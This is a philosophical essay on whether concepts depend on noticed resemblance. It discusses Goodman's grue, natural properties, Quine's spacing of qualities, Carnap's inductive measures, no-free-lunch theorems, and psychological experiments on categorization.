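Goodman argued that mentioning a time doesn't set "grue" apart from "green", because which word's definition mentions one depends on the words we start with. He introduced "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before midnight and to green things not examined by then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention midnight to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before midnight, or bleen and not examined by then. This resembles the exchange of "round" and "matched". *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as examples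 of the same relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

Goodman makes the same point about prediction without any invented words. A scientist plots the pressure and volume of a gas, and the first few points fall on a straight line. The next point will be like them if it falls on that line too. If it falls anywhere else, some curve will still pass through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. Goodman concludes that the future will be like the past, but he isn't sure in what way.

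Goodman suspected that people's habits of prediction settle what counts as similar, rather than similarity guiding their predictions. In his account of projectibility, "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it, and other words for the same things, in successful predictions far more often. This describes the difference accurately enough, but it doesn't explain why people first made predictions about green things rather than grue ones.

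### Natural properties

David Lewis's answer to the dilemma is that some properties are more *natural* than others. He distinguished *abundant* properties, one for every class or predicate, from *sparse* properties, the few that make things alike when they share them. He thought that physicists have a short list of perfectly natural properties, including the charges and masses of particles. Other properties are natural to some degree, and "green" is much more natural than "grue". On this view, Goodman's count and Watanabe's theorem don't undermine objective similarity, because they give equal importance to properties that are hardly natural at all.

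This makes "resemble" demanding enough that premise 2 is no longer trivial, but it also makes the premise false of "grue". Instead of claiming that every concept needs resemblance, a defender can claim this only of projectible concepts. The argument about general knowledge would still work, because someone who wants to know what unexamined emeralds are like needs projectible concepts. People do know some general truths about grue things, such as that they are all green or blue, but they know this from the definition and didn't have to examine emeralds to learn it.

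It is hard to say in detail which properties are natural. As Blumson notes, ordinary objects don't typically resemble one another in the fundamental properties of physics. The ball and the mitten, for example, are alike in being red, which is not one of those properties. The theory therefore has to count some less fundamental properties as natural, but not so many that everything becomes equally alike again.

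Armstrong tried to strike this balance with rules. If the ball has the properties of being red and being round, then being red and round is a property too. But no property is a disjunction of two others, as being red or round would be. Blumson, following the philosopher John Bacon, shows that these rules have an unwelcome consequence:

1. A thing is red exactly when it is either red, or both red and round.
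2. So being red is a disjunction of two properties, being red and being red and round.
3. Armstrong's second rule forbids this unless the two are really one property.
4. By the same reasoning, being round is the same property as being red and round.
5. Being red and being round are therefore the same property.

Since this applies to any two properties of the ball, the ball can have only one property. The same is true of everything else, so any two things that differ have no property in common and a resemblance of zero. Armstrong could answer that "red, or both red and round" is a long-winded way of saying "red" and not a real disjunction, but then he would need to explain which disjunctions are real.

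Blumson prefers to keep all the abundant properties and give them different weights. Being red counts for a lot in how alike two things are, while being red or green counts for less. A combination such as being red and round counts for at least as much as being red. Blumson leaves open whether these weights stand for Lewis's naturalness or for importance to someone.

Suppose that "red", "orange", "yellow" and "purple" all have the same weight. "Red or orange" should still weigh more than "yellow or purple", because red is more like orange than yellow is like purple. No formula could give this result from the weights of the four separate colours, so Blumson's rules only set limits on the answer. Whoever assigns the weights must already know that red is close to orange, so the weights record how alike the colours are but do not explain it.

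Quantities are also a problem. A two-kilogram weight is more like a three-kilogram weight than a ten-kilogram one, perhaps because the first two both weigh between one and four kilograms. But they also both fall within infinitely many narrower ranges, each of which should count at least as much, so the total is infinite. Blumson admits that such difficulties remain.

These problems affect attempts to define resemblance by properties. They are less serious for premise 2, which requires only that some things be more alike than others in ways that matter for prediction, even if no one can define that likeness. Hume's example of blue and green gives a reason to think that some resemblances have no further explanation.

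### Similarity for a purpose

Goodman considered weighting properties by importance, but he thought importance changes too quickly to support the fixed distinctions philosophers want. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, a pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, so each would group the bags differently.

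He also describes three glasses. The first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the first and third are more alike.

Goodman compares similarity with motion. The statement that something moves is incomplete until we add what it moves relative to. A statement of similarity also needs an addition, the respect in which the things are similar, but he thinks that here, unlike with motion, the addition makes the original word unnecessary. To say that the ball and the mitten are similar in both being red is only to say that both are red.

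This is right about some comparisons, but not about inexact ones. A crimson ball and an orange-red tomato are similar in colour, and we can't restate this by saying that both have a certain colour. Both are red, but so is a pillar box whose shade is even closer to the ball's, and we can't tell from "both are red" which pair is closer.

Goodman considers the objection that qualities, unlike whole objects, have fixed degrees of similarity that depend on how near they are in an ordering. Musical notes seem to be a good example, since they can be ordered by frequency. In that ordering, middle C is much closer to the D next to it than to the C an octave above. But people also hear the two Cs as alike in a way that C and D are not, so even the similarity of notes depends on which kind of likeness one has in mind.

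Psychologists make maps of colours and sounds by asking people to compare them in pairs or match them. Goodman accepts that, if different methods give nearly the same map, nearness on it is a good standard measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. But he denies that anyone could check the map against ordinary judgments of likeness, because ordinary conditions vary too much, and he concludes that the experiments "create rather than reflect" a measure. This conclusion goes too far, because if several independent methods produce nearly the same map, the participants must have shared some stable tendencies, and we can learn about these from the map even if it leaves out much else.

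Similarity can be relative to a purpose without being arbitrary. If someone is thirsty, it is a fact about the liquids that the first and third will help and the second will not. Hacking (2007) defends Goodman along these lines in *Natural Kinds*. A class may well be relevant to a person because of a fact about the stars, a farm or the nucleus of an atom. On Hacking's reading, Goodman claims only that we can't say anything general about kinds except that some are relevant for this or that purpose.

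However, purposes cannot fully explain similarity for a learner. A thirsty child who wants more water already treats one drink as the same sort of thing as another. If she had to know her purpose before she could find any two things alike, she could never want the same sort of thing twice.

### Doubts about objective kinds

Lewis's theory assumes that nature has a privileged way of sorting things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes several ways of doubting this. Weak conventionalists think our classifications probably don't match any natural divisions, since we are poorly placed to find them. Strong conventionalists deny that there are any such divisions, and think a botanist's classification is no more faithful to nature than a cook's. John Dupré, whose *promiscuous realism* is less extreme, holds that there are countless real ways of dividing up the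 world and that we choose among them according to our interests. For example, gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, although botanists don't place them in the lily genus, and Dupré considers both groupings legitimate.

Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, defends a position close to Dupré's. He says that a category is a natural kind *for a domain* if scientists can't study that domain successfully without it. Plato compared classification to carving an animal at its joints, but Magnus objects that a butcher cuts up an animal for only one purpose. Scientists can study the same pig as cells, as molecules or as metabolic processes, and he thinks none of these ways of dividing it is more natural than the others.

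Dupré and Magnus reject a single privileged classification, but neither has to treat "green" and "grue" as equally good. A category that scientists can't do without must help them predict and explain, and no one has found "grue" useful for this in mineralogy. Premise 2 requires only that each useful classification group things that are alike in some way that supports predictions, not that one classification be the best.

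Strong conventionalism is a more serious threat because it reverses the explanation the premise offers. Goodman suggests a similar view when he writes that applying a term to certain objects "may itself constitute rather than arise from" a similarity among them. Red things would then be alike because we call them all "red", so their likeness couldn't explain why we call them that.

Nobody has told the child who points at a fire engine that the word applies to it, yet she and her father agree, as they will about thousands of other things that neither has seen before. If likeness came only from using the word, this agreement would be a coincidence. Something about the things, the two people, or both must lead them to the same answer.

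### Quine's spacing of qualities

Quine attributed much of the explanation to the people. According to Premise 3, a learner acquires a concept only by registering a resemblance, and Quine's argument begins with what would happen if a learner found everything equally alike. He made the point about habits as well as words. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. In Quine's terms, the animal has a *spacing of qualities*, or quality space, in which the circle is nearer to the ellipse than to the triangle.

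Suppose the child has no such spacing, so that everything she meets is equally similar to everything else. Her father praises her for saying "red" when she sees the ball. Quine points out, in a passage quoted in *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (1976), that a rewarded response would become attached "equally and indiscriminately to any and every future episode". She would say "red" to the mitten, the coal, the cat and the sound of rain. If her father then corrected her about the coal, she would apply the correction to everything too and stop saying "red" altogether, so she could never form a habit of saying it to some things and not others.

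A learner might adjust her spacing through experience, for instance by learning to pay more attention to colour and less to size. But to learn this from particular cases and apply it to new ones, she would have to treat the new cases as like the old ones, so she would already need some spacing. Quine concludes that some standard of similarity must be innate.

This argument is convincing, but it establishes very little about what is innate. It doesn't show that infants have an inborn spacing for colours in particular, or that the inborn spacing is the one adults use. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), from the blog Evolving Thoughts, suggests in a comment on Quine that we inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. That seems compatible with Quine's argument, since a disposition to form different standards after different experiences is already a way of treating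 experiences as more or less alike.

The argument also helps with entrenchment. Before midnight, a father who meant "grue" by some word would hold up the same leaves and limes as a father who meant "green". The child has no record of past predictions to help her choose between the two meanings. She still takes the word to mean "green", presumably because a green leaf and a green lime are close together in her quality space, while a green leaf and a blue sapphire are not.

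### Why the spacing works

An innate spacing could be unsuited to the world. In "Natural Kinds", Quine asks why ours leads to so many correct predictions, and answers that natural selection has favoured creatures whose sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature. An animal that treated poisonous and harmless berries as alike, whatever their colour, would tend to leave fewer offspring than one that could tell them apart.

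One objection, based on "grue", is that natural selection seems unable to favour "green" because it can respond only to what has already happened. Until midnight tonight, an animal that grouped things by whether they were grue would have done exactly as well as one that grouped them by whether they were green. But such a definition could use other times, and animals whose groupings switched at some moment in the past would have made bad predictions afterwards and fared worse. An animal would also need some way to register the date to group things by whether they were grue, and nothing in its history would have favoured such a mechanism.

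The evolutionary account explains why we have the spacing we do, but it doesn't justify relying on that spacing. Anyone who accepts it has already trusted predictions based on past observations. Quine didn't mind this, because he thought philosophers could use scientific results to explain how people come to know things without first proving that science is reliable.

He also thought the innate spacing is only a starting point. In the passage from "Natural Kinds" that Evolving Thoughts reproduces, he says that a person's sense of similarity changes with age, and that scientists eventually adopt standards that depend on their theories. By those later standards, things are similar to the extent that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Two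 pieces of jade may look alike but be different minerals. Colour matters much more to people choosing fruit than to a physicist looking for laws.

Magnus writes that Peirce, Russell and Quine all thought that natural kinds belong to an early stage of thinking and that scientists should eventually eliminate them. On this view, once chemistry is mature, chemists don't need to say that two samples are similar, because they can say what each consists of. This doesn't affect premise 3 if we restrict the premise to the first concepts a learner acquires, since people must learn to tell one instrument reading from another before they can become chemists.

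In a note quoted in Hubálek (2025), *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, Quine wrote that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not, but also that similarity "is projected on the world from our associations". The two remarks are consistent if the objective fact is about a creature and its surroundings together. For example, it may be an objective fact that a child who has learned to respond to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, even if nothing in the shapes themselves makes one comparison more important than another.

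That reading defines similarity by behaviour, as Quine wanted. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* explains that a behaviourist who uses similarity to explain a child's responses must define it without reference to mental states. But if two things count as "similar" just when the child's response to one carries over to the other, it is true by definition that a child generalises only to similar things. Quine's claim that some ways of carrying responses over must exist before any learning is still informative. Two small calculations make this claim precise.

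### Carnap's two measures

In his later work on inductive logic, Carnap tried to say how strongly evidence supports a prediction. His method was to list every way the world might be, give each a weight, and use the evidence to rule some out. The result depends on the choice of weights.

Suppose a plant has three tomatoes, each either sweet or not. There are eight complete descriptions of the tomatoes, which Carnap called state descriptions. We could give each description a weight of 1/8. Or we could first give equal weight to each *structure*, which specifies only how many tomatoes are sweet. There are four structures (none, one, two or three), so each gets 1/4, and the descriptions that share a structure divide its weight equally.

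| First tomato | Second tomato | Third tomato | Equal weight on descriptions | Equal weight on structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | sweet | sweet | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| sweet | sweet | not | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| sweet | not | sweet | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not | sweet | sweet | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| sweet | not | not | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not | sweet | not | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not | not | sweet | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not | not | not | 1/8 | 1/4 |

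Before anyone tastes a tomato, the chance that the third is sweet is 1/2 on either assignment. Now the child eats the first two and finds them both sweet, which leaves only the top two rows. With equal weight on descriptions, the chance that the third is sweet is:

(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2

With equal weight on structures, it is:

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

On the first assignment, the child has learned nothing about the third tomato from the other two. The chance that the next one is sweet would still be 1/2 after a million sweet tomatoes. On the second assignment, that chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one sweet tomato and to 3/4 after two, and it approaches 1 as the number of sweet tomatoes grows.

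Equal weight on complete descriptions makes learning from experience impossible, though it may look like the more impartial choice. Carnap preferred equal weight on structures, which favours uniform worlds because it gives the case in which all three tomatoes are sweet three times the weight of any mixed case. Both assignments obey the laws of probability, so a learner who expects the next tomato to be like the last two is relying on more than those laws.

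Even the second assignment needs a choice of predicates. Suppose a jeweller examines two emeralds before midnight, finds both green, and will examine a third tomorrow. Applied to "green", the calculation gives a 3/4 chance that the third is green. Applied to "grue", it gives a 3/4 chance that the third is grue, and therefore blue. These chances add up to more than one, so they can't both be right. Carnap's solution was to allow only purely qualitative predicates, which mention no particular time or thing. But speakers who start with "grue" and "bleen" would say that "green" fails this test. The assignment of weights has to come with a preference for some predicates over others, which is roughly what Quine's spacing provides.

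### No free lunch

The second calculation concerns learning a word from examples. A box contains eight blocks, one for each combination of red or green, round or square, and large or small. A teacher tells a child whether a new word, "blick", applies to each of five blocks, and the child has to guess about the other three. The word applies to all three red blocks among the five and to neither of the two green ones. The child has to guess about one red block and two green ones.

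The examples do not settle the answer. Each of the remaining blocks may be a blick or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, ways of labelling them, and all eight are consistent with what the teacher has said. A child who goes by colour will guess that the red block is a blick and the two green ones are not. Across the eight possible labellings, she gets:

- all three blocks right in one case
- two right in three cases
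- one right in three cases
- none right in one case

That is twelve correct guesses out of twenty-four, the same as she would expect from tossing a coin. Suppose another child expects the pattern to reverse, and guesses that the red block is not a blick and the green ones are. She also gets twelve right. So does a child who goes by shape, or one who follows a far more sophisticated rule, because any guess about a block is right in exactly half of the eight labellings.

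In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. No learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible labelling of the unseen cases, so a method that does well on some labellings must do badly on others. To succeed, a learner needs a *bias*, a tendency to favour some labellings over others that fit the examples equally well.

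Learning can still succeed, because real teachers don't choose labellings at random. The average gives all eight labellings equal weight, just as Carnap's first assignment does with complete descriptions, but a word that applied to two of the remaining blocks for no reason would be of little use. The child who goes by colour does well with human teachers because they tend to have words for the groupings that she finds natural. Their quality spaces are probably much like hers, since she and her teachers inherited them from common ancestors.

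A bias can always be described as a sense of similarity, by counting two blocks as similar whenever the learner tends to give them the same label. But a child might favour the hypothesis that "blick" means "red" because it is the shortest rule that fits, without comparing the remaining blocks with the earlier ones in any other way. The theorem shows that she needs some preference of this kind, but not that she has to notice how alike the blocks are overall or feel any likeness between them.

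Both calculations describe worlds in which things resemble each other. The word "sweet" can be true of all three tomatoes, and four of the eight blocks are red. If no feature ever recurred, Carnap could not have asked whether the third tomato would be sweet like the others. The learner needs a bias because things are alike in too many ways, and she has to choose among them.

Qualia also play no part in the calculations. A machine with a light sensor could give uniform cases more weight, or sort the blocks by colour before trying any other rule, and it would meet the need for a bias as well as the child does. The child's preference for colour may work through how the blocks look to her, but that would be a fact about how humans happen to learn. Neither Quine's argument nor the theorem gives a reason to think that every learner must work the same way.

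## Concepts formed by definition, theory and causal contact

According to premise 3, a learner acquires a concept only by noticing a resemblance. In its restricted form, the premise applies directly only to her first concepts, and all her later concepts depend on those. Many concepts seem to come from definitions, purposes or theories instead, so they are a good test of whether any concept can be acquired without depending, even indirectly, on noticed resemblances.

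### Definitions, roles and purposes

A pupil can learn what a prime number is from a one-sentence definition: a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Once she understands this, she can work out that 97 is prime without having seen another example. Judging by similarity would mislead her, because 91 looks like the primes 89 and 97 but is 7 × 13, and 2 looks unlike the other primes because it is the only even one.

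In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they agree that no odd number is odder than another. So a number's resemblance to familiar examples may affect how good an example it seems, but it doesn't determine whether the number is odd.

Other concepts depend on a thing's role. A grandmother who comes to dinner is a guest until she goes home, although she looks the same in both houses. A hedge, a locked door and a river can all be barriers, but a river is not a barrier to a duck. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, distinguish attributes, such as being red, which a thing can have on its own, from relations, such as being larger than something else. "Guest" and "barrier" depend on relations, so a learner who attended only to the attributes of guests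 would never find what they have in common.

A shared purpose can group even more varied things. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) studied what he called *ad hoc categories*, which people make up to serve a goal. His examples include things to save from a burning house, which might be the children, the dog, some jewellery and the family photographs. People can form this concept in a moment, even if they have never saved anything from a fire. Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, discusses another of Barsalou's examples, things to take on a camping trip. He grants that these are alike in being good to have when camping, but calls this a "tautological similarity" that does little to explain how people construct the category.

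### Theories and hidden natures

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people's theories of how the world works hold their concepts together. In their example, a man at a party jumps into the swimming pool with all his clothes on, and the other guests conclude that he is drunk. They can conclude this without having seen drunk people jump into pools before, because being drunk would explain what he did. In a passage that Medin and colleagues quote, Murphy and Medin conclude that similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence".

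Hampton compares this kind of classification with the history of medicine. Doctors first describe a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that tend to occur together, and some patients fit it better than others. If researchers then discover that an infectious organism causes the symptoms, doctors can define a disease by its cause and test for it directly. A doubtful case is then one with an unclear test result, rather than one with only some of the symptoms. In this example the theory replaces a grouping by similarity, but the researchers needed that grouping to know which patients to examine.

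In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word such as "water" applies to things because of a hidden nature that speakers may know nothing about. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes quenches thirst but is chemically different from water. He argued that a visitor from Earth who called it water would be wrong, even in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of. The word applies only to the same liquid as the samples that speakers on Earth have drunk, washed in and named.

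If Putnam is right, premises 2 and 3 concern different similarities. The concept of water applies to many samples because they are similar in composition, but a child learning the word notices that they are clear and wet, and may never learn anything about their composition. Premise 3 as stated is therefore false for "water", because it requires her to notice the similarity that makes the concept apply. A defender can weaken the premise to require only that she notice some similarity that usually accompanies similarity in composition. The weaker premise still implies that a learner who notices no similarity at all can't acquire the concept.

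Contact with samples probably can't replace noticing similarities altogether. The water in a child's glass is also a liquid, a drink and something cold, and contact alone doesn't settle which of these sorts the word "water" stands for. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem. Something about the learner has to settle it. It may be her innate spacing of qualities, or a belief that stuff which looks and behaves alike usually has the same hidden composition.

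Putnam's example of elms is harder for premise 3. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet held that his word "elm" applied only to elms, because he used it as the experts did. He had noticed nothing that elms share and beeches lack. Still, he could wonder whether elms were dying out, which requires at least a thin capacity to think of many trees as one sort. So premise 3, even in its weakened form, is false of "elm" in Putnam's case. It might still be true of a community, since somebody has to be able to tell the trees apart.

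Psychologists have tested whether people use "water" as Putnam thought. *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm* (Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala, 2009) describes an experiment by Barbara Malt, who compiled a list of liquids that contain H₂O and liquids that merely resemble water. People's beliefs about the presence of H₂O only partly explained which liquids they called water. Nobody calls tea water, for instance, although tea is mostly H₂O. Woo-kyoung Ahn and others replied that "water" is ambiguous, which may have confused the participants. That seems plausible, since "There's water in this tea" and "This isn't water, it's tea" can both be true.

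### One thing with many signs

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan treats many concepts as abilities to recognise the same thing by different signs. A child can recognise her mother by her face, her voice or her footsteps. Millikan extends this account from individuals to stuffs and kinds, so that a person may recognise milk by its taste or colour, and mice by their squeaking or the traces they leave in a cupboard. The signs belong together because the same individual, stuff or kind produces them, even when they don't resemble one another.

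This is a good objection to the idea that every concept has one characteristic look, but a weak one to premise 3, because each sign has to recur. The child recognizes her mother's footsteps today because they sound like yesterday's. She can connect the footsteps with her mother's face even though the two are not alike, but she must have experienced them together, as people do with lightning and thunder.

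Following one thing continuously requires even less similarity. A boy who watches a caterpillar turn into a butterfly in a jar can think of the two as one animal, although they are very different, by keeping track of it. From one moment to the next, the animal hardly changes. But this only lets him think about that one animal, and he needs more to form the concept of a butterfly.

### The coin and the pizza

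If people classify things by similarity, they should put an object in whichever category it more closely resembles. Lance Rips (1989) tested this by asking people to imagine a round object halfway in size between a US quarter and the smallest pizza. According to Thibaut and Dupont's *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, a participant who estimated the quarter at one inch across and the smallest pizza at five would be told about a three-inch object. One group chose the category the object belonged to, and another chose the category it was more similar to.

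For pairs of this kind, 63% of the first group chose the category that varies in size, such as pizzas, while 69% of the second group chose the one with a fixed size, such as quarters. Both answers are reasonable. All quarters are the same size by law, so a quarter can't be three inches wide. But most pizzas are much more than five inches wide, so the object is closer in size to quarters than to pizzas in general.

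Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994. They also tried descriptions that added a detail typical of the fixed category, such as being silver-coloured. The table shows how often participants chose the more variable category.

| Description of the object | Chose it as the category | Chose it as more similar |
|---|---|---|
| Size only (Rips) | 63% | 31% |
| Size only (Smith and Sloman) | 67% | 50% |
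| Size and a typical detail (Smith and Sloman) | 23% | 26% |

Smith and Sloman found a smaller gap than Rips did, and it disappeared when they added the typical detail. Most participants then classified the object as a quarter, although it was still too big to be one. Stewart and Chater, in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, add that Smith and Sloman obtained Rips's result only when participants had to explain their choices aloud.

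Stewart and Chater looked for a similar effect with categories that people learn by sight. They showed 64 students circles with a dot somewhere on the edge. In one category the dots were close together, and in the other more spread out. The students then classified a dot midway between the nearest examples of each. When they had seen the examples one at a time, they tended to put it in the tighter category, which it resembled more. When the experimenters made the difference in spread more noticeable, the students tended to choose the more spread-out category, which was more likely to contain a dot that far out. Apparently, people can classify by resemblance or by probability, and they go by resemblance unless something draws their attention to a reason not to.

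Thibaut and Dupont obtained a much clearer separation. They taught 22 students at the University of Liège to sort unfamiliar shapes into two categories. Each shape had four "legs", grouped as one and three in the first category and as two and two in the second. The top was more conspicuous than the legs, and was mushroom-like in many shapes in the first category and angular in many in the second. The test included shapes with the legs of one category and the top of the other.

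Eleven of the students had never seen either top in the wrong category. Ten of them sorted the mixed shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the same top. The other eleven students had seen one exception in each category while learning, and only two of them answered this way.

Thibaut and Dupont conclude that sorting and judging similarity are the same process applied to different features. The arrangement of the legs is also a visible similarity, though the students had to discover it by guessing and hearing whether they were right. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that learners go by overall resemblance, and it fits well with the view that they look for resemblance in some respect. Rips's participants, by contrast, relied on a fact about how governments make coins.

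### Altered animals

Rips also told people about a bird-like creature that turned into something like an insect after contact with toxic waste. It later mated with one of its original kind, and their young looked like ordinary birds. Participants rated the changed creature on a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect). The average rating was about 7 when they were asked which kind it was more typical of, but about 4.5, slightly on the bird side of the 5.5 midpoint, when they were asked which kind it was more likely to be.

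Frank Keil (1989) told children similar stories. In one, doctors dye a raccoon black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Children of about five mostly said that it was now a skunk, while those of about nine mostly said that it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages agreed, however, that doctors who turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder had really made a bird feeder. So the older children accepted that some things can change kind, but they seem to have thought that what makes an animal a raccoon is something the doctors hadn't altered.

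Many adults are less firm about this than Keil's older children. Hampton described an animal born to two zebras that was fed a special diet and now looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third of his participants agreed that it was really a zebra. The stories may explain the difference, because a diet during development might change an animal throughout, while dye changes only the outside. Later experimenters used stories like Rips's and found that the gap between the two ratings disappeared when different people gave each one, and that few participants consistently based their judgments on a hidden essence.

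Pothos and colleagues explain some of these results by similarity. If a creature changes gradually, each stage resembles the one before, so people might count the last stage as the same kind as the first. Someone who believes in essences might expect the opposite, because species evolve slowly, while abrupt changes, such as a snake shedding its skin, usually don't change an animal's kind. In their first experiment, 62 students read about imaginary aliens called Tristals, which pollution from a spaceship had changed in one step or two. The students who read about two steps were more likely to say that the creatures were still Tristals. The result was reversed for animals from Earth. People may therefore rely on resemblance when they know little about a creature and on ideas about its hidden nature when they know more.

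These findings are evidence against any general claim that people classify animals only by their hidden natures, and also against the theory that concepts are based only on looks, since some people in every version disregarded the creature's appearance. Premise 3 can still be true if those people first learned "bird" and "raccoon" from how the animals look, but none of these experiments tested whether they did.

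### What a shared name tells a child

According to *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026), people use categories to recognise things, make inferences about them and name them. Premise 3 is most plausible for recognition. To study inference, *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) used pictures of things that share a name but do not look alike.

In one set, four-year-olds saw a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark that looked more like the dolphin. An experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", and said that the tropical fish breathes underwater while the dolphin comes up for air. She then asked how the shark breathes. The twenty sets covered animals, plants and substances. Adults had rated the lookalike pairs 5.49 for similarity on a seven-point scale, and the pairs with the same name 2.46.

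The 19 children who took this test went by the name 68% of the time, and none consistently went by looks. Other children gave the expected answer 88% of the time when the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, so that its name matched its looks. Children who saw only the last picture, without hearing about the others, were right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. Adults who took a harder version, with questions about the hearts of birds and bats, went by the name 86% of the time.

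The children did not always rely on the name. When they had to choose a coloured dot for the last picture, the name made no reliable difference. When asked about something that depends on size or shape, such as an animal's weight, they chose by name 49% of the time. But four of the 20 children consistently chose by looks, as they should have, and four others consistently chose by name.

A name could be one more feature for a child to compare, so that the shared name of the shark and the tropical fish outweighs their difference in looks. Gelman and Markman tested this objection by giving the matching pictures different words, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and children still chose by category 63% of the time. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though later experimenters found that young children succeed mainly with pairs of words they often hear together, as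 "bunny" and "rabbit" are.

The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* reports research that challenges the belief, dominant for decades, that even very young children take labels to mark categories. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues have argued that only adults, not young children, do this. They also found that hearing a word can distract a small child from a picture, which would give names an advantage unrelated to categories.

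Sloutsky holds that four-year-olds still rely on similarity, which includes the sound of a shared name, whereas Gelman and Markman hold that they already expect things with the same name to share properties they can't see. Even if Gelman and Markman are right, their view need not count against premise 3, because the children in these experiments are not forming the concept of a fish from nothing. They already know various kinds of fish and are learning from an adult that the shark is another.

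Gentner and Namy (1999) found that similarity can itself help children look beyond appearance. Children who learned a new word for one object were as likely to extend it to something that looked similar as to another member of its category, such as a banana if the object was a fruit. Children who learned the word for several members of the category more often chose the other member, even when each object they had seen looked more like the object outside the category. A child who compares an apple with a pear apparently notices things about them, perhaps that people eat them, that she would have missed in either one alone.

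### Games and families

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein finds no feature common to all games. Chess has winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it does not win or lose. Chess and tennis require different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring o' roses requires hardly any. He finds that games are connected by overlapping similarities, which he calls *family resemblances* because members of a family are alike in the same way, some sharing a nose and others a way of walking.

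Wittgenstein's games are much like Goodman's two-coloured discs, where no colour is common to all three. But Wittgenstein would see nothing wrong with having a word for such a group. His example shows that premise 2 is too strong if it means that everything a concept applies to must be alike in one respect. It may be too strong even if it means that any two instances must be noticeably alike, since games at opposite ends of a chain may have very little in common.

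Premise 3 does better, because the learner goes from one game to the next by noticing similarities. But she also has to learn where the concept stops applying. A war resembles chess in several ways, yet nobody concludes that it is a game. To learn such limits, she probably depends on correction, as the child learning "red" did when her father told her that something was orange.

In psychology, Rosch and Mervis turned family resemblance into a theory of everyday categories, opposing a long tradition that treated membership as all-or-none. As Hampton explains it, people form a prototype, an ideal or average member, and count things as members if they are similar enough to it. The theory predicts that categories will have unclear boundaries and that people will sometimes contradict themselves, because they may compare an item with the prototype in different respects each time.

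Hampton found many such contradictions. People agreed that a blackboard is school furniture and that school furniture is furniture, but denied that a blackboard is furniture. In one group, 80% counted tree houses as buildings, while in another everyone counted them as dwellings that are not buildings. Someone who applied a definition of "building" consistently could not accept both answers.

Hampton also reanalysed an earlier set of judgments about everyday categories. How typical an item seemed predicted quite well whether people counted it as a member, especially for sports. Some exceptions were items like whales, which look like fish but technically are not, and tomatoes, which technically are fruit. *Words, kinds and causal powers* says that adults rarely group objects by their common properties and usually go by a common, abstract essence. Hampton's results make that hard to accept as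 a general description.

### Likeness in role, cause or structure

Psychologists who base concepts on similarity can reply that most of the counterexamples assume too narrow a view of similarity. Hampton distinguishes surface similarity from deep similarity. Two mushrooms may look nearly the same although one is delicious and the other deadly. If a small detail of their shape tells them apart, that detail will matter more to a cook than everything else about them. Anyone who examines a whale's lungs and warm blood can see that it resembles other mammals, even without a theory of evolution.

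Medin and colleagues make a similar reply that appeals to relations. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back. The adult's answer also describes a similarity, but in what the two things do. Medin and colleagues accept Goodman's point that similarity means little until someone specifies the respect in which things are similar. They still consider similarity useful to psychologists, because they think the process of comparing two things helps to determine those respects systematically.

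The respects in which people judge things to be similar can change. People find a raccoon and a snake more alike when they are thinking about pets. Beginners in physics group problems by their surface features, while experts group them by the principles needed to solve them. Even babies of ten to twelve months, who at first generalised from one cup to others by overall similarity, switched to generalising by the bottom of the cup once they had experienced how it keeps things in.

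This reply defends premise 3 only where a learner can notice the deeper likeness before she has the concept. The babies probably can, since they noticed that cups with bottoms hold things, though nobody had defined "container" for them. A toddler who has met a closed gate and a high step could likewise notice that both stopped her. So a concept such as "barrier" may well come from noticed likenesses, though these are in what things do.

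The reply is empty for prime numbers, because the only relevant likeness between 2 and 97 is that both satisfy the definition, and a pupil who could already recognise this would have the concept. The same is true of things to save from a fire. Hampton himself accepts that people have a separate ability to think with explicit definitions and goals, which makes little use of similarity. He may be right that most people find this kind of thinking difficult and that similarity is the basis of most people's concepts most of the time, but premise 3 is about every concept.

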